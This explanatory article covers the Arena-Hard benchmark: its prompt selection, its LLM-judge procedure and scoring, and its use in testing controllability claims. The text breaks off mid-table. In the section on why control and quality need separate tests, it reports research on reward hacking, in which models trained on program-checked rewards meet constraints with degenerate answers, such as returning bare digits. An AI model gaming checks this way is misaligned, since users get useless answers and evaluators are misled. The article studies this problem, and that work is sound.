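# Arena-Hard: how the benchmark works and how it is used to test controllability claims

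## What is Arena-Hard, and what is a controllability claim?

Arena-Hard is a benchmark for large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its prompts are difficult requests that real people typed into a public website, most of them technical. To test a model, a researcher collects its answer to each prompt and pairs it with the answer from a fixed older model, the baseline. Another language model, the judge, picks the better answer in each pair. The score is the tested model's win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins after some weighting for ties and strong preferences. A score of 50% means the model's answers are on a par with the baseline's.

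Model developers use such scores to compare versions of their models. Researchers who work on controlling models, for instance making them answer at half the usual length, use the scores to show that the control did not make the answers worse.

The benchmark comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, some of whom had also built Chatbot Arena. On that public site, later called LMArena and now Arena, visitors type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models from these votes. It published its first leaderboard in May 2023 and had evaluated more than 400 models by April 2025 (LMArena, 2025). A rating typically rests on more than 10,000 prompts per model, and gathering that many votes takes too long for a developer with a new training run every few days. Arena-Hard also uses real prompts and compares two answers, but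 a language model picks the better one instead of a visitor. At launch, this cost about $25 per tested model.

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, first described Arena-Hard publicly in an April 2024 blog post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The full paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), followed in June and also described BenchBuilder, the automatic pipeline that selected the prompts. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning the next year (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025).

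Arena-Hard has two versions. Version 0.1, from 2024, has 500 prompts and uses OpenAI's GPT-4-0314 as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Version 2.0, from 2025, has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) divides the hard prompts into 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) lists the baselines as o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones. It also reports that the software uses GPT-4.1 as the judge by default, while the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5.

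A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version and the judge. On LMSYS's first v0.1 leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4%, Llama 3 8B 20.6%, and the very small Gemma 2B 3.0%, all against GPT-4-0314. These scores can't be compared directly with v2.0 scores, because v2.0 uses a stronger baseline model.

### Open-ended answers and checkable instructions

Most older benchmarks come with an answer key. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, a program compares the model's letter with the correct letter. Arena-Hard's prompts are open-ended, so they have no key. Here is an invented prompt of the same kind: "Two customers can book the last seat on our site if they click at the same moment. We use PostgreSQL and can't go offline. How do we fix this?" Several different answers would work. A good answer has to explain the cause, propose a fix that works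 on a live system and mention what might go wrong, and no short program can check all that.

Experts could grade the answers, but Li and colleagues ruled that out as too slow and costly and used an LLM judge instead. They also chose pairwise comparison, in which the judge only has to decide between two answers to the same prompt. MT-Bench, an earlier benchmark, could have its judge score a single answer from 1 to 10, but it is hard to know whether a 7 on one prompt means the same as a 7 on another.

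Tests of instruction following do not need a judge if code can check whether an answer complies. The best-known example is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, including word limits, a fixed number of bullet points, all lower-case letters and no commas. A prompt might be "Explain why bread rises, in fewer than 80 words and without any commas." A few lines of code can count the words and search for commas. Zhou and colleagues avoided instructions such as writing in a funny tone, because nobody can say exactly when an answer has complied.

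Even checkable instructions can be hard to score correctly. If a prompt demands a particular closing sentence and the model puts it in bold, a simple text match fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed both a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks the answer with bold and italic marks removed and with the first or last line cut off. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction on 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one, so the choice of score made little difference for that model.

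The larger weakness is that the program checks only the word count and commas. "Bread rises because bread rises" would pass because it has fewer than 80 words and no commas. An LLM judge would probably reject it, but the result would then depend on the judge being right, which Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### The two parts of a controllability claim

A controllability claim is the claim that some method makes a chosen property of a model's behaviour follow a setting or an instruction. The property may be length, format, tone or the amount of reasoning before the answer. Usually the claim has two parts:

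- **The control claim:** the target property moves as requested.
- **The quality claim:** general quality does not fall.

For example, a method might be designed to halve the length of answers on request. The control claim is that a question that normally gets a 400-word answer will get one of about 200 words when the user asks for half the length. The quality claim is that the shorter answers are as correct and useful as the full-length ones.

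*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes the same two demands. A text must meet its control condition, and it must also be fluent, helpful and varied. The survey's example of meeting only the first demand is an answer to a gardener that reads "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical.

Work on length control tends to measure compliance and quality separately. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) measures compliance by how often the answer has exactly the requested length and how far it misses on average, as a fraction of the target. For example, a 230-word answer misses a 200-word target by 15%. An LLM judge rates quality. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) presents a prompting method in which the model plans its text and counts words as it goes. The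 paper claims that this improves length control and maintains or enhances output quality. Five of the seven models tested benefited from the method.

The quality claim can concern either the halved answers or the ordinary answers the model gives when nobody has asked for half, and papers do not always make clear which. A prompting method leaves the model untouched, so its ordinary answers cannot change. Retraining alters the model's weights, so every answer may change, including those to users who never touch the length setting. Standard Arena-Hard tests the ordinary answers, because its prompts do not ask for halved ones. To test the halved answers, a researcher has to add that request to each prompt.

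The control claim also has a formal version. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a project led from Apple, took it from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. They treat a conversation as a system that starts from an opening prompt $x_0$. At each turn the user picks an input from a set $\mathcal{U}$, and a fixed function measures the model's output. For length, that function simply counts characters or words. The reachable set after $t$ turns contains every measured value $y$ that some choice of inputs can produce:

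$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{\,y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U}\ \text{give}\ y_t=y\,\}$$

A model is controllable on a set of values if, for some number of turns, the reachable set from every opening prompt equals that set. Because this is strict, Cheng and colleagues also define a partial version, which keeps the values a user can reach from most openings. In their toy example, the user asks for sentences of one to ten words. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, the model is controllable on those four lengths at the 75% level.

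Cheng and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how closely the result matches the request, and measure it separately from whether a value can be reached at all. A user might be able to get 200 words, for example, but only by asking for 120. Both properties matter for the halving method, since a user who has to guess which number to type does not have much control.

Their experiments give some reason not to assume that a model is controllable. They asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and corrected the models over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three became fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for strings of a given length but poorly calibrated on formality, so success with one property is weak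 evidence of success with another.

This definition does not include quality. If the measured value is length, 200 words of repetition meet the target as well as a good 200-word answer does.

### Why each part needs its own test

A model's scores on tests of the control claim can improve while its answers get worse. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for satisfying constraints that a program can check, and compared it with the model they had started from. The table below includes AlpacaEval, a benchmark closely related to Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares the model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with a fixed baseline's answers.

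| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | checkable instructions | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| AlpacaEval | open-ended quality | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |

Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other abilities as slight. That is fair for mathematics and knowledge, but the model lost more than a third of its score on AlpacaEval, the only test in the table that measures open-ended answers.

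This affects which quality tests a paper should run. *LARFT* (2026) trains models to hit length targets, and uses MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that general ability survived. A program can score the answers on all four. In the Tülu experiment, MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed and IFEval scores rose, so a researcher with only those three results would have missed most of the damage. LARFT may not have done any damage, but these tests could easily miss it if it had. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which presents another length-control method, does include Arena-Hard v2.0 in its evaluation.

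The Tülu result concerns ordinary answers, while *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines answers given under a constraint. The study used IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval with 58 new constraints, built by Pyatkin and colleagues. LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request was rated 9.33 when the prompt added no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. The program gave this answer full credit, but the judges rated it 2.00.

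Yoon and colleagues then trained five model configurations on program-checked rewards alone. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They also tested a modified reward that considered how natural an answer was to the request without its constraints. This avoided the loss of quality on these models, with an average of 4.59, but raised constraint satisfaction to only 34.6.

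Some of the loss in quality may come from the request itself. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice, which no model could make as useful as a normal recipe. Halving an answer's length is a milder case. A 200-word explanation may have to leave out a caveat that fits into 400 words, and a judge comparing it with a full-length baseline answer may penalize the omission, even though the user asked for brevity. Anyone who claims that quality does not fall when answers are halved therefore needs to state whether the comparison is with the full-length answer or with the best answer of that length.

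A general benchmark has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a failure of control. If the halving method did nothing and the model ignored every request for a shorter answer, its Arena-Hard win rate would not change, and the method would appear to preserve quality perfectly. Adding the request to the prompts would not reliably expose the failure, because the win rate is based on which answer the judge preferred and does not compare word counts with a target.

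A model's general strength also doesn't show that it can be controlled. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were leading models when Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in 2025, and both scored below 50% on it. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested in 2026, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers to the user's request. The direct evidence for the halving method is much simpler and consists of the length of the answer to each prompt with and without the halving request.

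## How were the prompts chosen, and what do they ask for?

Much of what people type into Chatbot Arena is of little use for comparing strong models. Many first-time visitors, for example, just type "hello", which nearly every model handles well. BenchBuilder, the pipeline that produced Arena-Hard's prompts, uses language models to search user prompts for the minority that take skill to answer, so nobody has to read them all. For v0.1, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts and kept 500.

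### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues first removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and anything that was not in English.

The next step sorted the remaining prompts by topic. An embedding model from OpenAI converted each prompt into a long list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. An algorithm called UMAP shortened the lists, and another called HDBSCAN grouped prompts whose lists were close together. This produced about 4,000 topics, and a language model named each one.

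GPT-4-Turbo then checked every prompt for seven qualities. A prompt's quality score is the number of qualities it has, from 0 to 7. The table below gives a shortened question for each quality and applies it to the invented seat-booking prompt from the previous section.

| Quality | Question about the prompt | Seat-booking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does it ask for a well-defined output? | Yes, a fix for one fault |
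| Domain knowledge | Does it test knowledge of a particular field? | Yes, databases |
| Complexity | Does it have several parts or levels? | Yes, simultaneous clicks on a live system |
| Problem-solving | Must the model analyse a problem and devise a solution? | Yes |
| Creativity | Does it need a creative approach? | No, standard fixes exist |
| Technical accuracy | Must the answer be correct and precise? | Yes, a wrong fix still sells the seat twice |
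| Real-world application | Does it relate to practical use? | Yes |

The prompt scores 6, the lowest score Li and colleagues accepted. They also discarded every topic whose prompts averaged below 5.

The topic rule can remove a demanding prompt because other prompts in its topic score low. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) checked a much larger pool of prompts for the same seven qualities. One of their examples, which has six of the qualities, is a request for a home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce, with exact amounts. BenchBuilder would drop that request if HDBSCAN had grouped it with casual gardening questions that brought the topic's average score below 5.

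More than 500 topics passed. Li and colleagues picked 250 of them at random, drew two prompts from each, and made sure that none contained personal information or offensive content. Because every topic supplies two prompts, a topic with thousands of Python questions has the same weight as a small one on guitar chords.

The April 2024 blog post, which Arena now hosts, describes the topic rule differently, giving a minimum average of 6 and saying that 250 topics met it. The paper's account of the same 500 prompts is later and more detailed.

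Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo score 75,000 Arena prompts, and 17.9% had six or more of the seven qualities, but only 0.2% had all seven. If GPT-4-Turbo's scores followed a similar pattern, nearly every prompt that passed the cut-off of 6 lacks exactly one quality. That quality is probably creativity in most cases, because it was the rarest of the seven, at 26.1%, and all four of the six-quality examples in the Hard Prompts post lack it. The selection therefore leans heavily towards technical problems.

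### How well the selection works

Li and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found 85.6% agreement. That is decent for a single label, but a prompt is kept only if it receives at least six of the seven labels. If the 85.6% refers to single labels and the errors are independent, all seven labels would match on only about a third of prompts. The check involved no people, so it would also miss any mistake that all four models make.

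Some of the prompts in the released dataset, *arena hard auto v0.1*, look like labelling errors. One is a routine question about Android apps, "How to add toolbar in a fragment?" It seems to involve neither complexity nor creativity, and a prompt that lacks both can score at most 5. Another prompt is a pasted error message from an Android build, with no question attached.

In a second check, Li and colleagues tested whether prompts with higher quality scores are better at telling models apart. They sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of a stronger and a weaker model, using three pairs that included GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet against Claude 3 Haiku. In all three, the stronger model's lead tended to grow as the quality score rose. This supports using the score to choose prompts, although GPT-4-Turbo is also the model that scores prompts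 in the pipeline.

The comparison with randomly chosen prompts is better evidence because it uses the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors as the reference. Li and colleagues drew two random sets of 500 Arena prompts and ran the same 20 models on them. They also applied BenchBuilder to 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It found 185 good topics, containing more than 4,500 prompts in total. Two prompts from each of the best 125 topics became a second benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto. A random set of 250 WildChat prompts was its control.

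In the table, separability is the share of model pairs that a benchmark can tell apart with confidence. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the benchmark's ranking of the models matches the ranking from visitors' votes, and 100% means both rankings have the same order.

| Prompt set | Separability | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (500) | 80.5% | 94.7% |
| Random Arena prompts, first set (500) | 74.7% | 64.7% |
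| Random Arena prompts, second set (500) | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| Wild-Hard-Auto (250) | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| Random WildChat prompts (250) | 75.6% | 45.5% |

For the three Arena sets, the judge compared each pair of answers once instead of the usual twice, so the separability of 80.5% is lower than it would be in a normal run.

Selection improved separability by only 4 to 11 percentage points but made a very large difference to the ranking. This is slightly odd, since visitors cast most of their votes on ordinary prompts, which a random sample ought to resemble. A likely explanation is that two decent answers to an easy prompt differ mainly in style, and the judge may favor different styles than visitors do. BenchBuilder found prompts that rank models well, which is a different aim from finding prompts that represent what people ask.

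The pipeline doesn't depend on GPT-4-Turbo as the annotator. When Llama 3 70B labelled the prompts instead, the benchmark had the same correlation with visitors' votes as Arena-Hard (96.4% on a smaller group of ten models) and slightly lower separability (84.4% against 88.9%). Li and colleagues estimate that labelling 200,000 prompts costs $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and $45 with Llama 3 70B. Both estimates multiply the number of prompts by an average of 250 tokens, the units in which developers charge for text. The annotator's instructions alone run to several hundred words, and it also has to explain its labels, so the real cost was probably higher.

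### What v0.1 and v2.0 contain

Most v0.1 prompts are requests for help with a technical task. In *arena hard auto v0.1*, one user wants to know how memory affects a program on Amazon's cloud service, another asks for a proof in algebraic number theory, and a third pastes in Arduino code and asks for improvements. Other users want a sad chord progression in C major or a way to use AI in private equity. The prompts average 406 characters and range from 29 to 9,140, according to *arena_hard*, a documentation page for the evaluation software EvalScope. The long ones tend to contain pasted code or complete programming-contest problems.

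Some topic labels don't fit their prompts. A request for 15 "attack vectors" in manufacturing, a security question, is under "Approximate Vector Subset Selection". A question about Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* is under "AI & Sequence Alignment Challenges". The algorithm seems to have matched words with different meanings in different fields. This does little harm to the benchmark, because the topics are only used to keep the prompts varied, but the labels are a poor basis for reporting results by subject.

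The hard prompts in version 2.0 are all on coding or mathematics, so the business questions of v0.1 have no obvious place among them. The separate creative writing prompts cover some of what the seven qualities tend to exclude. Li, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena Categories* that Chatbot Arena's own creative writing category excludes a request for a thank-you email but includes a request for a humorously sarcastic one.

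The BenchBuilder paper documents prompt selection only for v0.1, so its cut-offs, topic counts and comparisons with random prompts may not hold for v2.0.

Version 2.0 appears to be the latest. LMArena's official collection, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, lists one dataset, last updated on 1 May 2025. Lushtaku and colleagues included only v0.1 and v2.0 in their software in August 2026, and Yorke was still using v2.0 that October. The April 2024 post had told readers to expect frequent new benchmarks, and cheap updates were one of the main arguments for an automatic pipeline.

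### What the selection leaves out

The largest omission is everyday requests, such as "What is cake", which has one of the seven qualities, or a question about who was president of the United States in 1975, which has four. Hard prompts made up only 37% of new prompts on the site in 2025, even after their share had risen, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. In the same count, mathematics made up 7% and creative writing 12%, while each makes up about a third of v2.0.

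A model's performance on hard prompts can differ a lot from its performance on ordinary ones. In the Hard Prompts post, Li and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B was roughly level with GPT-4-0314 in visitors' votes on English prompts generally, but fell well behind on the hard ones. Its score on Arena-Hard v0.1, also measured against GPT-4-0314, was low too. Someone who wanted a chatbot for simple questions would therefore underrate Llama 3 8B if they relied on Arena-Hard.

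Arena-Hard also leaves out conversations with several turns, which accounted for about 18% of new Arena prompts in LMArena's 2025 count. In one v0.1 prompt, the user sets a probability puzzle about two dice, asks the model to refine its analysis over several rounds, and tells it to wait for input after each one. The benchmark never sends that input, so the judge sees only the first round. This gap matters for controllability because settings are supposed to last. A user who asks for short answers at the start of a conversation expects the tenth answer to be both short and good.

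The third gap is language, and m-Arena-Hard partly fills it. Its first edition consists of the v0.1 prompts, machine-translated from English. Cohere For AI's dataset page, *m-ArenaHard*, lists 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, including English. The languages include Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese but not Bengali or Swahili. *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual judges, describes the second edition as 500 prompts from v2.0 with translations into 22 further languages. Lushtaku and colleagues count 498 prompts. Either figure suggests that the edition omits the 250 creative writing prompts.

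Results in English do not reliably carry over to other languages. Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight open models on v2.0 in English and on the second edition of m-Arena-Hard in four other languages. Olmo-3-7B won 13% of comparisons in English and Tiny Aya Global, a smaller multilingual model, won 2%. Both won 3% in Polish. Scores that low have almost no room to fall, so it would be hard to tell from m-Arena-Hard whether a control method had damaged either model's Polish. The benchmark would work better for Qwen3.5-9B, which won 41% in Polish and 57% in Chinese.

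m-Arena-Hard translates Arena-Hard's prompts into other languages, so it adds no new kinds of request. Its Polish prompts, for example, are translations of what English-speaking Arena visitors asked, usually about code or another technical subject.

### Does Arena-Hard test "general" instruction following?

Researchers often use these benchmarks to support claims about general ability. *Tower+* (2025), for example, presents models specialized in translation and uses m-Arena-Hard in five languages to test their "general capabilities". This is a reasonable way to check whether a translation model can still do other demanding work, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles the ordinary requests that BenchBuilder removed.

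"Instruction following" has a similar problem. Every Arena-Hard prompt is an instruction in the broad sense, but Chatbot Arena treats instruction following as a separate category from hard prompts. Li and colleagues define the category as carrying out detailed directions precisely, with domain knowledge and problem-solving secondary. Their example is a request for three paragraphs about dogs with exactly five adjectives in each, followed by a list of three care tips. Such prompts can easily fail BenchBuilder's test. In the Hard Prompts post, a request for ten sentences ending in "apple" has only three of the seven qualities. Some do pass, such as an example of a hard prompt on Chatbot Arena that requests a paragraph with the word "CODE" hidden in the second letters of its sentences.

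Models that do well on hard prompts usually follow instructions well too. Li and colleagues compared the site's leaderboards for different categories and found fairly high correlations between all of them. But Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model from 2024, was strong on complex prompts and weaker than other top models at following basic instructions. OpenAI's o1-mini did well on mathematics and hard prompts but poorly on creative writing.

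These correlations come from comparing different models, most of which developers had trained to be good at everything. A control method makes a targeted change to a single model, which could worsen one kind of answer without affecting others. Suppose a researcher retrains a model to halve the length of its answers on request, and its score on v2.0's hard prompts stays the same. That is evidence that the model still handles coding and mathematics problems in English about as well as before. But the retraining might have made its recipes vaguer or its stories duller, and the hard prompts would be unlikely to show this.

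Some of these gaps are easy to close. Arena-Hard v2.0 includes the creative writing prompts, so a paper can report both scores. AlpacaEval covers simpler requests, and it was the test that revealed the Tülu model's loss of quality. Neither benchmark tests long conversations, so claims about those need a separate test.

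## How are two answers turned into a score?

Arena-Hard's judge reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one of five verdicts: the first or second answer is significantly better, the first or second is slightly better, or the two are about equal. The software converts these verdicts into wins and losses for the tested model. The win rate is wins divided by the total of wins and losses.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

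The judge receives the prompt and the two answers, which appear as the work of "assistant A" and "assistant B" without the models' names. Its instructions ask it to:

1. Write its own answer to the prompt before judging anything.
2. Compare both answers with its own, and identify and correct any mistakes.
3. Consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. If the prompt is ambiguous, a request for clarification counts as more helpful than a guess.
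4. Consider creativity and novelty, where the prompt calls for them.
5. Look for important information that the answers leave out.
6. Explain its evaluation and then give one of the five verdicts.

The instructions are the same for v0.1 and for the hard prompts of v2.0. The instructions for v2.0's creative writing prompts leave out the first step, so the judge compares the two answers only with each other.

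Li and colleagues have the judge work through the problem before comparing the two answers, to make the judging more consistent. This should also make the judge harder to mislead with a confidently worded wrong answer.

One full published judgment compares two answers to a request for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, which writes tunes as letters and numbers. Answer A was GPT-4's tune and answer B was GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The judge first composed its own tune. It then wrote that GPT-4's tune had two distinct sections, as folk tunes often do, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's was more basic, and it rated answer A slightly better.

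The judge also reported no significant mistakes in either answer, but both have bars of the wrong length. Each tune is marked as 4/4, which means four beats in a bar, yet GPT-4's bars have only two beats and GPT-3.5-Turbo's have three. The judge missed this even though it had first written its own tune with bars of the right length. A single judgment can't show how often this happens, but a long and orderly explanation can miss a basic error.

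The judge's instructions affect the score as well as the explanation. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under different instructions. When the judge had to give only a verdict, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.09 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of prompts that ended in a tie rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The shorter instructions also no longer asked the judge to write its own answer or look for mistakes, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

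### Why the judge sees each pair twice

After the first verdict, the software swaps the answers and runs the judge again. In the folk tune example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's tune would become answer A and GPT-4's would become answer B. The judge is not given its earlier verdict.

The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges tend to favor an answer for its position, often the first. This is called position bias. Swapping puts each model's answer in each position equally often. It also doubles the number of verdicts, to 1,000 for the 500 prompts of v0.1 and 1,500 for all 750 prompts of v2.0.

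Swapping the order of the answers stops position bias from favoring one model, but it doesn't make the judge's choices better. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every model exactly 50%. A judge that did this on a fifth of prompts would turn a true score of 40% into 42%. Position bias therefore makes differences between models look smaller, including any loss of quality that a control method causes.

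### How much each verdict counts

According to Yorke, a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one and a tie as half. The same weights apply to losses. Li and colleagues wanted large losses to lower a model's score more than small ones.

Suppose a model answers ten prompts and so receives 20 verdicts. The table below shows an invented set of results.

| Verdict on the tested model's answer | Number of verdicts | Wins | Losses |
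|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tie | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Slightly worse | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Significantly worse | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **20** | **19** | **13** |

The win rate is 19 out of 32, or 59.4%. If strong and slight preferences counted equally, the model's 9 wins and 4 ties from 20 verdicts would give it 11 out of 20, or 55%. The weighting raises the score because the model has more strong wins than strong losses.

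This affects how a control method's side effects appear in the score. Suppose a model starts with ten slight wins and ten slight losses, for a score of 50%. If the method makes two of the winning answers slightly worse than the baseline's, the score falls to 40%. If it instead ruins those two answers, turning them into strong losses, the score falls to 33%. Arena-Hard is therefore more sensitive to a few ruined answers than a simple count of wins would be. That seems reasonable, since a user can often live with a slightly worse answer but not with a useless one.

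The factor of three is still a choice, and other weights give very different scores. A Stanford page that presents LMArena's v0.1 data puts the five verdicts on an evenly spaced scale from 0 for a strong loss to 1 for a strong win, so a slight win is worth 0.75. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 71.4% and ranks fifth on this scale, but scores 85.2% and ranks third on LMArena's own leaderboard. Neither score is wrong, but anyone who compared them without knowing the weights would think Claude had become much worse.

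### From verdicts to a win rate

Arena-Hard calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a strength, written $\theta$. The probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

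Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so the software looks for the values that make the actual verdicts most probable. This is simple when every comparison involves the same baseline. Set the baseline's strength to 0 and call the tested model's chance of winning $p$. If the model has $W$ wins and $L$ losses after weighting, the likelihood of the results is proportional to

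$$p^{W}(1-p)^{L}$$

This is largest when $p=W/(W+L)$. In the example, $p$ is 19/32, the same 59.4% as before, and the model's strength is $\ln(19/13)$, or about 0.38.

For a plain Arena-Hard score, the Bradley-Terry model gives the same result as dividing the wins by the total. It is more useful on Chatbot Arena, where models face different opponents and a simple win rate would favor models with weak opponents. Arena-Hard needs it mainly for style control, which adds terms to the formula.

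Chatbot Arena reports strengths on the Elo scale. A model's Elo rating is its strength times $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, plus a constant. A strength of 0.38 is therefore a lead of about 66 Elo points over the baseline.

The Bradley-Terry model can also use more information than wins, ties and losses. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had LLM judges rate answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. They then converted the difference between two answers' ratings into a probability of winning, so a narrow win counted for less than a clear one. They estimated this conversion from data rather than choosing a fixed weight such as three.

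Kargi and Salinas tested the method on 55 models from Chatbot Arena. On average, its ratings differed from those based on visitors' votes by 17.9 Elo points. When they used only wins, ties and losses, the average error was between 27.5 and 63.4 points, depending on the judge. An error of 17.9 points would turn a 50% win rate into about 53%, and an error of 63.4 points would turn it into about 59%. Knowing how strongly a judge prefers an answer is therefore useful, which supports Arena-Hard's decision to separate strong and slight preferences, although it doesn't show that three is the right weight.

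### The confidence interval

A model's score would be somewhat different if Arena-Hard had used another 500 prompts of the same kind. Li and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw verdicts at random from the model's results until there are as many as in the original set. The same verdict can come up more than once.
2. Calculate the win rate from this new set.
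3. Repeat the process 100 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates.

The interval for the 20 invented verdicts would run from roughly 35% to 80%, which is too wide to be useful. With 1,000 verdicts in the same proportions, it would run from about 56% to 63%. Claude 3 Opus's published score on v0.1 is 60.4%, with an interval from 57.9% to 62.9%. GPT-4-0314 has no interval because it is the baseline, so its score is 50% by definition.

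These intervals are probably too narrow. Each prompt produces two verdicts on the same pair of answers, and they usually agree, so 1,000 verdicts contain less information than 1,000 separate prompts would. Yorke avoids this by drawing whole prompts instead of single verdicts. The v0.1 software also stores a strong preference as three separate rows and draws the rows individually, as if the judge had reached the same verdict three times. In the example, this would shrink the interval from 56–63% to about 57–62%.

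The bootstrap largely accounts for random variation in the judge's verdicts between runs, because that variation adds to the spread of the verdicts it resamples. It does not account for anything that shifts the verdicts systematically, such as the choice of judge or the wording of the judge's instructions.

### How style control works

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers and may also favor headings, bold text and lists. Style control estimates how much of a model's score comes from these features and removes that part. LMSYS (2024) introduced the method for Chatbot Arena's votes, and Li and colleagues adapted it to Arena-Hard.

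They add four terms to the Bradley-Terry model. With the baseline's strength set to 0, the probability that the tested model wins a comparison becomes

$$p=\sigma\big(\theta+\gamma_{1}z_{\text{length}}+\gamma_{2}z_{\text{headers}}+\gamma_{3}z_{\text{bold}}+\gamma_{4}z_{\text{lists}}\big)$$

Each $z$ measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each $\gamma$ measures how much that feature affects the judge's choice. The software estimates the strengths and the four $\gamma$ values together. For the adjusted score, it sets every $z$ to 0 and calculates $\sigma(\theta)$.

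Length is the number of tokens in the answer. For the other three features, Li and colleagues use the number per token, while LMSYS's first version for Chatbot Arena used the total number. The total tends to rise with length, so by that measure a long answer with a normal amount of bold text would look heavily formatted.

The difference in each feature is relative to the two answers' combined value:

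$$d=\frac{f_{\text{model}}-f_{\text{baseline}}}{f_{\text{model}}+f_{\text{baseline}}}$$

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a difference of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the second far more easily. AlpacaEval's length adjustment starts from the absolute gap, so it would treat the two cases alike. Finally, Li and colleagues rescale $d$ to get $z$, which puts the four features on a similar scale.

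Take the model that won 59.4% of its comparisons, and suppose that all its answers have 600 tokens, the baseline's all have 400 and the formatting is identical. The relative difference in length is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Suppose also that rescaling means dividing by 0.2, so $z_{\text{length}}$ is 1, and that the software estimates $\gamma_1$ as 0.3. The model's total lead of 0.38 then has two parts:

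$$0.38=\theta+0.3\times 1$$

The model's strength is 0.08, and its adjusted score is $\sigma(0.08)$, or 52%. Most of its lead over the baseline came from writing longer answers.

The software could not have estimated $\gamma_1$ from this model alone. If the model's answers are always 50% longer than the baseline's, we can't tell whether it wins because of their length or their content. The estimate has to come from other models and from prompts where the difference in length varies. Yorke therefore included Arena-Hard's published verdicts on 27 other models when calculating a style-controlled score for GPT-4.1 mini. This method assumes that extra length gives every model the same advantage.

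The adjustment can be large. The table below comes from LMArena's v0.1 leaderboards of November 2024.

| Model | Average tokens per answer | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
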